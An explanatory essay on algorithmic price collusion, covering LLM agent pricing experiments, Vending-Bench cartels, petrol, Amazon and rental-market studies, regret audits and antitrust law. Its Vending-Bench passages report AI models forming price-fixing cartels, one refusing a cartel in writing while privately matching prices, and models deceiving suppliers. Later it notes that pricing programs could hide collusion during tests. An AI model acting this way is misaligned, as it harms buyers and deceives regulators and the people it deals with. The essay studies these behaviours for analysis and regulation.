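The high prices described so far arose without any agreement. Explicit collusion, in which sellers agree on prices, is easier to recognise because it leaves a record in their messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents all paid a wholesale price of 10 and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

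When the agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report price levels, and matching prices alone don't establish collusion. If the products were identical, competing sellers would also end up at the same price, just above 10.

Copies of one model also tend to act alike whether or not it benefits them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In a repeated game where each agent could gain by betraying the others, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Similarity can therefore lead agents to an outcome that hurts them as easily as to a high price.

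### Cartels among vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, by the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, is a longer test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena in early 2026. The later Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

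Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

One Fable 5 case falls between explicit and tacit collusion. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the model refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so an investigator who read only the messages would have seen just the refusal.

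Explicit agreements don't necessarily hold either. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others agreed. The lower price reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it a chance to win its rivals' customers.

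Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 comes from the test in which each model runs its business alone, so it can't show whether colluding or breaking agreements was profitable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both wrongly report it as a result of this competition.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in any of their four games in the September round, though all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped forming cartels, but the results don't suggest that models collude more with each generation.

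These simulations show that some models will propose or join a cartel when their only goal is to make money. We can't infer from them how often a deployed agent would do so, partly because a model may detect that the business isn't real. Fable 5, for example, wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then went ahead with it.

### Reasoning, imitation or wording?

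Prices changed when Fish and colleagues altered only the prompt, so wording clearly matters. But it can't explain everything, because Lee gave four models the same prompt and profit gains in their single-model markets ranged from −0.15 to 0.79. Those differences must come largely from how the companies built and trained the models.

Good reasoning about rivals doesn't explain Lee's results well. Some of the all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price every agent had started with, and the agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But a seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. The agents used game-theory terms without calculating the gain from a price cut. How often a model's notes mentioned price wars didn't predict high prices either. DeepSeek's notes mentioned them in 53% of periods,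 more than any other model's, yet DeepSeek was among the quickest to undercut. However, it may also have had more price wars to write about.

Models that write notes like Gemini's may be imitating what people have written about collusion. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn such behaviour from antitrust cases and academic papers, including their own, but add that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's choices to particular documents. Testing this explanation would require training otherwise identical models with and without such texts.

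More reasoning might help agents avoid obvious mistakes like the price of 3.00, but it doesn't necessarily make them compete. GPT-5.2 still charged well above the competitive price at a high reasoning setting.

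## What do data from real markets show?

Pricing software has raised prices in some real markets and lowered them in others. Margins at German petrol stations rose where all the competing stations adopted it. Sellers on Amazon cut their prices when they started using it, though some later found a way to raise them again. US landlords who used the same software charged rents that look partly coordinated. There is much less evidence that programs learned to collude on their own, because researchers rarely see the algorithms. Of these three cases, only the petrol software is clearly described as learning from the results of its own prices, and that description comes only from its makers.

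### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany makes petrol stations' prices public, so researchers can follow every station closely. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe the research in an article of the same name. The software's suppliers say that their programs train on past prices, sales and costs, then keep learning from the sales that each new price brings. They also say that most stations using the software let it run without human intervention.

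Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They measured how often the price changed in a day, how fast the station reacted to its competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its biggest changes in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when the software came onto the market.

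Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might adopt the software when its local market is changing anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of whether its headquarters supported the software. Such support makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. This method works only if the brand didn't change something else that affects margins at the same time.

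On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins didn't rise when only some of them adopted. When all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in similar markets where none had. A margin is the price minus the wholesale cost, so the pump price rises by a much smaller percentage. If a litre sells for €1.50 with a margin of €0.10, a 40% higher margin raises the price to €1.54, an increase of less than 3%.

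Other papers cite different figures for this study. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, give 38% as the general effect of adoption, but an effect that large appeared only where all stations adopted. The 28% that Doane, Froeb and colleagues cite in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* comes from an earlier version of the study.

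The most informative result is the difference between markets with one adopter and markets with two. If the software only helped stations respond better to demand, stations without competitors and stations that were the only adopter in their market should also have gained from it. In markets where all stations adopted, they also became more likely to cut their price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching. A fixed rule to match any lower price would produce the same pattern without learning.

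### The delay before margins rose

Assad and colleagues' 2021 working paper reports that margins in two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. We would expect this delay if the programs had to learn to coordinate, but it is hard to explain if they came with high prices built in.

But a year is only about 1% of the time that the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues would typically have needed to learn if they had set prices hourly. The commercial programs may learn faster, and training on historical data gives them a head start.

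The delay has other possible explanations. Managers may have overruled the software at first, or a supplier may have updated it for all its customers. Estimation errors can also build up gradually, as in the model by Baek and colleagues, but only if both stations use software that ignores the other station's prices.

Whether the stations bought their software from the same supplier also matters. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The researchers couldn't observe which program each station used, so they couldn't tell whether separate programs had learned to coordinate or a single program was setting prices for both competitors. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of the software to find out.

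### Sellers on Amazon

Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing tools, which typically follow fixed rules such as "charge slightly less than the cheapest competitor" and don't learn. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* tracks prices before and after sellers started using these tools. The sellers cut their own prices by 17% on average and market prices fell by about 10%, so in this case automation increased competition, at least at first.

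Companies that sell these tools responded by developing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose the two sellers from the pricing example each use a rule that undercuts the other's price by 0.10 but never drops below 2.

1. The sellers undercut each other until both reach 2.
2. Seller 1's program then resets its price to 5. Seller 2's rule only says to stay 0.10 below seller 1, so it immediately raises its price to 4.90.
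3. The undercutting starts again from there. If seller 1 resets whenever the price reaches 2, the average price is about 3.50.

When seller 1 charges 5, seller 2 earns 28.1 at a price of 3.75, compared with 25.5 at 4.90. A person setting seller 2's price could choose 3.75, but the rule can't. Because the rule's response is predictable, seller 1 can reset its price without much risk.

When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. If the two average effects applied to the same $20 product, its market price would fall to $18.07 and then rise to $20.13. The effects come from different sets of products, so this example only gives a sense of scale.

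The resulting cycles look like the Edgeworth cycles of Maskin and Tirole, but Musolff finds that a model in which sellers choose rules for their software rather than individual prices fits the data better. That model predicts that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price. Such cycles were relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Musolff warns that if the available tools stay the same, the cycles could spread and prices could rise considerably.

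### Apartment rents in the United States

Rent-setting software raises a different issue, because many competing landlords get their price recommendations from the same company. The largest supplier, RealPage, settled a federal antitrust lawsuit in November 2025 (Rico, 2025). Its program YieldStar forecasts supply and demand, estimates how sensitive renters are to price, and recommends a rent for each apartment. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of its recommendations.

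Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied annual rents and occupancy in 37,216 buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They drew on conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used algorithmic pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings were using it, nearly all with YieldStar or a rival program, LRO.

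They first compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users of the software charged lower rents than other landlords and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software helps landlords respond to demand, since coordination would have kept rents up. The higher rents in the recovery could come from responding to demand or from coordination.

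To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings used the same program. Where the share was larger, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Strong demand would normally raise both rents and occupancy, so this looks more like landlords holding out for higher rents together. The share of buildings using the other program had no significant effect. But the buildings' costs might also differ between neighbourhoods, so the researchers added a more formal test in ten cities:

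1. They estimated how renters choose between buildings. When one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for it falls by about 3.3%. When all the buildings in the data do so, demand for them falls by only 1.3%, because renters have fewer alternatives.
2. From this they calculated the markup over cost that landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of a program maximised their combined profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the cost that each theory implies.
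3. Having many similar buildings nearby should lower a landlord's markup but shouldn't affect its costs. The better theory is therefore the one whose implied costs are less closely related to nearby competition.

For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured the explanation that users of the same program priced for their combined profit. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO, both above the 1.96 threshold for significance. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

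Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019, or about 1.7% of the average rent in the ten cities. Across 4.2 million apartments, that would be $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives the annual total as $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure.) Their conference slides lead with a much higher estimate, $53 per apartment. This assumes that RealPage, which bought LRO in December 2017, coordinates the users of both programs, and the evidence for that is weak. The test for 2018 and 2019 couldn't distinguish full coordination from competition, and the purchase had no detectable effect on rents or occupancy. That could mean there was no coordination to extend, or that the programs were still running separately, as RealPage says they were.

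The $24.90 figure covers only the effect of coordination, not the software's total effect on rents. In Seattle in 2009, few landlords used the software and its response to weak demand mattered more than coordination, so its users charged less overall. By 2019, coordination and the software's response to demand were both pushing rents up.

### How solid is the rent estimate?

The estimate depends heavily on the model of renters' choices. In the 2024 version of the study, demand fell by a median of 4.8% when one building raised its rent by 1%, and by 1.9% when all of them did. Both figures are nearly 50% larger than those in the 2026 version. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates what coordination costs renters, but its appendix shows that it used the study's older figures, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

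Doane and colleagues accept that there may be a small effect, which they put at roughly 1.5% of rent, but doubt that landlords have much to gain from coordinating. Occupancy averaged 94.3% in February 2026. Competitors that are nearly full can't take many tenants from a landlord that raises its rent, so an agreement with them would add little. Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts reduce the value of keeping an apartment empty in the hope of a richer tenant, which should lower rents. These arguments come from a model, and two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. High occupancy could explain why the estimated effect is small, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

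### Other recent field studies

Companies can run experiments to measure how their own pricing affects their profit and sales. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes tests in which an online retailer compared algorithmic with manual pricing in several countries. The algorithm did well enough on both measures that it now makes most of the company's algorithmic pricing decisions for sales campaigns, but the tests didn't measure how competitors' prices changed. In the two-seller market, cutting the price from 5 to 3.75 would raise profit by 3.1 in a test that ended before the rival responded, even if both sellers later ended up at 3.33 and earned less than before.

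The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) covers far more of the economy but has to infer which firms use AI pricing from their job advertisements. Prices respond more to monetary policy in sectors where AI pricing is more common, but this does not show whether prices are too high. Other studies compare price levels. In Zhao and Berman's Amazon data, algorithmic pricing is linked to lower prices where customers have high search costs.

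### What market data cannot separate

High prices after sellers adopt pricing programs have at least four possible causes: a better response to demand, shared data, tacit collusion, and programs that misjudge demand. The two-seller market shows why these causes are hard to distinguish.

| What happens | Price | Units each seller sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete, normal demand | 3.33 | 6.67 |
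| Demand rises by 2 units per seller, and both programs respond | 4 | 8 |
| A shared supplier's program gives the other seller's profit half the weight of its client's own | 4 | 6 |
| Both programs misjudge demand because their prices have moved together (a correlation of 0.5) | 4 | 6 |
| Each seller keeps its price at 4 because the other would punish a cut | 4 | 6 |

Sales figures can separate the second row from the others, which is why occupancy was so useful in the apartment study. But they can't separate the last three rows, which have the same prices and the same sales. The match between the shared program and the misjudged demand also holds for other numbers. If the shared program gives the other seller's profit a weight of w, both sellers charge 10/(3 − w), which is the earlier formula for misjudged demand with w in place of the correlation. Some kinds of honest mistake will therefore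 also produce prices that pass a test for maximising combined profit.

Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge this, and write in their slides that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion". RealPage's software might calculate rents from how renters respond when one building raises its rent, or from how they respond when all of RealPage's clients do. It could do the second by design, or because its statistical method confuses the two. Joseph Harrington has argued that a software supplier should want to recommend competitive prices, since high ones would put off new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices could help a supplier keep its existing customers, because the software would look more valuable as more landlords used it.

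Shared data also makes collusion hard to identify because it can improve each landlord's forecasts without any coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to test whether better information alone could explain the observed rents. They calculate which costs would be consistent with those rents if landlords competed in each period with any information they might plausibly have had. If none of those costs are plausible, better information alone can't explain the rents, and landlords would need some way of punishing those who charge less.

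Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that collusion can be established only by examining firms' policies, which researchers seldom see. Researchers can instead enter the market themselves, as Bramante (2024) did by running a custom repricing program on Amazon to study how commercial repricing programs compete. They can then choose when to change a price, much as in the forced-deviation test, rather than wait for a competitor to change one.

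### Why there is less evidence on recommenders

No study of rival recommenders described so far observed competing services in operation. The field evidence comes from tests within single companies, such as Pinterest's live test of its video recommender and Taobao's tests of its ranking modules. These tests show whether a new algorithm increases viewing or sales on that platform, but not whether the extra viewing was taken from a rival or changed what the rival's recommender learned.

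Prices are much easier to study than recommendations. A petrol station publicly displays one price for everyone, whereas a recommender shows each user something different and only the company has the full record. Researchers can compare a price with the wholesale cost, but to judge a recommendation they need to know what else the user would have liked. To see whether services specialise in different users, they would also have to follow the same people across several services, and no single company has those data. Petrol stations adopted pricing software at different times, which provided a comparison group, but large platforms have used recommenders for so long that there is usually no earlier period without them to compare with.

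The sudden closure of a large service could show whether its rivals had overspecialised. If they had, they should serve its former users badly at first and then improve as they collect data on those users.

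## How can algorithmic collusion be detected and prevented?

Investigators can look for algorithmic collusion by testing whether a pricing program punishes rivals' price cuts, or by checking its sales records for profitable price cuts that it failed to make. The second method also works when high prices don't depend on punishment, but it needs a lot of data and a good estimate of the seller's costs. Current US and European law mainly covers competitors that agree on prices or rely on the same software or data. It probably doesn't cover programs that learn to charge high prices independently.

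### Why the law requires an agreement

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes price-fixing as a chain of three steps: firms communicate, they adopt strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, and prices rise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, effectively prohibits only the first step. High prices are legal, and so is tacit collusion, in which firms collude without communicating.

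Courts have practical reasons for this. When one petrol station raises its price and another follows, the second may be accepting an invitation to collude, or both may be paying more for fuel. A court can't read the managers' minds to tell which. It would also need a workable remedy. In a 1988 case that Harrington quotes, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

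Pricing programs that learn separately fall outside this rule. Two competing managers may each buy a program without knowing that the other has one, or that prices will rise as a result. Harrington argues that a court would find no "meeting of minds" between the managers, even if their programs punish each other's price cuts. He also doubts that a court would find an understanding between the programs themselves.

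Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that US law can already be applied to tacit collusion between algorithms. In Sethi's view, tacit collusion between people is legal only because any rule against it would cause too many errors, and the assumptions behind that reasoning don't hold for algorithms.

### Testing a program for punishment

Harrington also thinks algorithms change the problem, but proposes a new rule. Investigators can examine a program in a way they can't examine a manager's hidden strategy. The law could therefore ban pricing algorithms with certain properties, above all those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, without requiring any evidence of communication. Investigators would read the code or, where it reveals little, feed in different price histories and record the resulting prices.

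It is hard to ban punishment without also banning competitive price cuts. Suppose seller 2 in the two-seller market cuts its price from 5 to 3.75. If its rival's program is competitive, it would respond with its most profitable price, 3.44, while a punishing program might charge 3.33. Both responses are sharp price cuts, and the rival's profit in that period differs by only 0.02 between them. An investigator would need very good information about demand to tell them apart. Harrington accepts that no definition will be perfect, and suggests judging a definition by how much more often it catches collusive algorithms than competitive ones.

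Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, say that real pricing programs take in too much information for anyone to test every combination of inputs. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour during a test, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

If high prices don't need punishment, a test for retaliation can fail in both directions. Programs with no memory can't punish anyone, so they would pass even if spontaneous coupling kept their prices high. A seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution would also pass. A ban on retaliation might catch the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited, but removing the retaliation wouldn't necessarily lower prices, because well-planned deviations were profitable despite it.

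### The regret audit, step by step

Hartline and colleagues propose examining a pricing program's results. They treat a seller as competitive if its prices are close to the best replies to the market it faced. The audit measures this with calibrated regret, also called swap regret. For each price the seller used, the regulator asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on those occasions.

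Suppose the sellers can charge only 3, 4 or 5, and seller 2 always charges 5. In each of 1,000 periods, seller 1's program charges 5 with probability 90%, and 3 and 4 with probability 5% each. Seller 1's true unit cost is zero.

1. The seller hands over its prices, its sales and the probabilities its program used. In this example it sold 5 units in each of 900 periods at a price of 5, 7 units in each of 50 periods at 4, and 9 units in each of 50 periods at 3.
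2. The regulator estimates what each price would have sold over the whole 1,000 periods. For a price of 4, it divides each sale of 7 by the 5% probability, which gives 140, counts the other 950 periods as zero, and gets an average of 7. This works because the program chose the 50 periods at random, so they are a fair sample.
3. The regulator finds the best replacement for each price. Charging 4 instead of 5 would have raised profit from 25 to 28, and charging 4 instead of 3 would have raised it from 27 to 28. Average regret is therefore 0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.75 per period.
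4. The regulator may not know the seller's cost, so it repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret.
5. It adds a margin for sampling error and compares the total with a threshold.

| Assumed unit cost | Profit at 3 | Profit at 4 | Profit at 5 | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 28 | 25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 22.5 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 1.05 |
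| 1.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 1, the seller fails if the regulator knows the seller's cost is at most 0.5. If the cost could be as high as 1.5, a price of 5 looks reasonable, and the seller passes as long as the error margin is small.

That margin is a serious practical problem because, by Hartline and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing a reliable result with 95% confidence could take about 380 million periods, even in this small example. This is a worst-case figure, so less data might be enough, but the audit suits busy online markets better than petrol stations.

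The original audit also requires the program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. A program that doesn't experiment can meet this requirement by occasionally choosing a price at random, which slightly reduces profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* relaxes the rule because a seller may have innocent reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The regulator instead assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it did try. In the example, a seller that never charged 4 would be treated as if it could have sold 9 units at that price and earned 36. It would fail the audit by a wide margin, so the seller has to collect evidence in its favour.

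### Can sellers pass the audit and still charge high prices?

Ordinary regret, which compares a seller's earnings with those from the best single price, would be too weak a test. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognise customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is zero or below. But it would have earned more by replacing its 0.66 price with 0.60, and calibrated regret measures this missed gain.

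Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raise a stronger objection, because in their market even a seller with no calibrated regret charged high prices. Its rival, which priced randomly, would fail the audit, so the audit has to cover every seller in a market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that auditing every seller for ordinary regret wouldn't offer the same protection, because one seller could lead another to high prices while both passed.

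Uncertainty about costs is harder to deal with. The 2025 paper simulated two Q-learning sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its true cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. Neither seller had lied about its costs. The paper suggests that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each industry, and notes that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to record the costs their clients enter.

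The audit in effect requires sellers to ignore how their rivals will react, which raises Judge Breyer's question again. A seller that keeps its price at 5 because it expects retaliation has high regret and fails the audit, even if a cut would lose it money in the long run. Hartline and colleagues consider this requirement fair for software, because firms can already get algorithms that meet it. A seller that prices too high by mistake would also fail, which is arguably good for buyers.

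### Training programs not to retaliate

Audits detect high prices after they occur. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, September 2026) presents CURB, a two-part method that aims to prevent high prices by changing how programs learn.

The first is a penalty for treating a rival differently after the rival cuts its price. The method labels each of the rival's recent prices as high or low relative to the median, then compares how often the program charged each of its own prices after a high rival price and after a low one. Suppose a program charges 5 nine times out of ten after a high price but only once in ten after a low one, and otherwise charges 3.33. These two patterns differ by 0.8, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the program loses 0.16 of reward per period, where 1 is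 the monopoly profit. This is more than the 0.11 that each seller gains in the two-seller market from charging 5 instead of 3.33.

The second part corrects the program's expectations. Every 100 periods, it receives five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate. Without this, two programs could stop reacting to each other and both keep charging the monopoly price.

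Sivachandran and Paleja tested the method in the logit market of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 runs of three million periods for each setting.

| Training method | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.88 |
| CURB, penalty strength 0.2 | 0.003 |
| CURB, penalty strength 0.5 | 0.002 |

With the penalty and invented experiences combined, both sellers ended up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. The penalty alone partly reduced the profit gain, and the invented experiences alone barely changed it. A penalty strength of 0.05 had little effect, and 0.1 had a partial effect. With three sellers, the profit gain came close to zero only at a strength of 0.5. The method also worked in a market where firms choose quantities, and it substantially reduced the profits of deep Q-networks.

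The theory is less convincing than these results. Sivachandran and Paleja offer a proof that, with two players and a strong enough penalty, equilibria that rely on punishment can't persist. In this market the required strength is at least about 1, twice the highest value they tested. The proof may also have a gap. They note that once a program's behaviour has settled, the penalty lowers its estimates for all prices equally. The same price therefore still has the highest estimate, so it isn't clear why the program would change its policy.

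Using the method in a real market would be harder. The invented experiences include the profit from each price cut. The researchers calculated this profit from the demand formula, but a firm would have to estimate it. Costs and demand also never changed in the simulations. In a real market, a competitive seller often has good reason to respond when a rival cuts its price, and the penalty would discourage those responses too. Firms would also give up most of their extra profit, so they would probably adopt the method only if the law required it.

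### What US and European law covers

The main US case concerns shared software. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company's software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents. The complaint also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software (Department of Justice competitive impact statement, 2025).

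The Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the case would end without a trial or any admission by RealPage. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* reports that RealPage would pay no fine, but could train its models only on data at least 12 months old and couldn't give clients rental data for areas smaller than a state. It would also have to make sure that certain features of its software don't help competing landlords align their prices, according to a Federal Register notice from the department. The settlement needed a court's approval. It covers only RealPage's software and the data that passes through it, so it sets no rule for landlords whose separate programs learn to charge high rents.

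Using older data may not remove every source of high rents, because a program that incorrectly estimates how renters respond to a single landlord's increase can make the same error with last year's figures.

Restricting shared data about demand could raise sellers' profits in some markets. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers whose demand changed at random. Prices were above the competitive level whether or not a third party told the sellers the current state of demand, but profits were lower and customers were better off when it did. When only one seller had the information, it lowered its price in periods of high demand, the other treated this as undercutting, and the resulting price wars kept prices low. The third party in this model only reported demand and didn't recommend prices, so the results provide little evidence about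 services that do both.

Two US states have gone further than the federal settlement. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries and covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes price-fixing claims easier to bring, because the complaint no longer has to rule out independent action. It still would not cover two sellers with separate programs unless they had conspired. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only landlords who set rents for homes using software that combines data from several landlords. It doesn't apply to programs that learn separately either.

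Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its algorithm's actions, just as it is for an employee's. A firm therefore can't blame its software for an illegal practice, but the guidelines don't make high prices illegal when algorithms learn them independently. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) calls the case in which programs discover collusion without human input the "Digital Eye" scenario, and treats it as a gap in Article 101.
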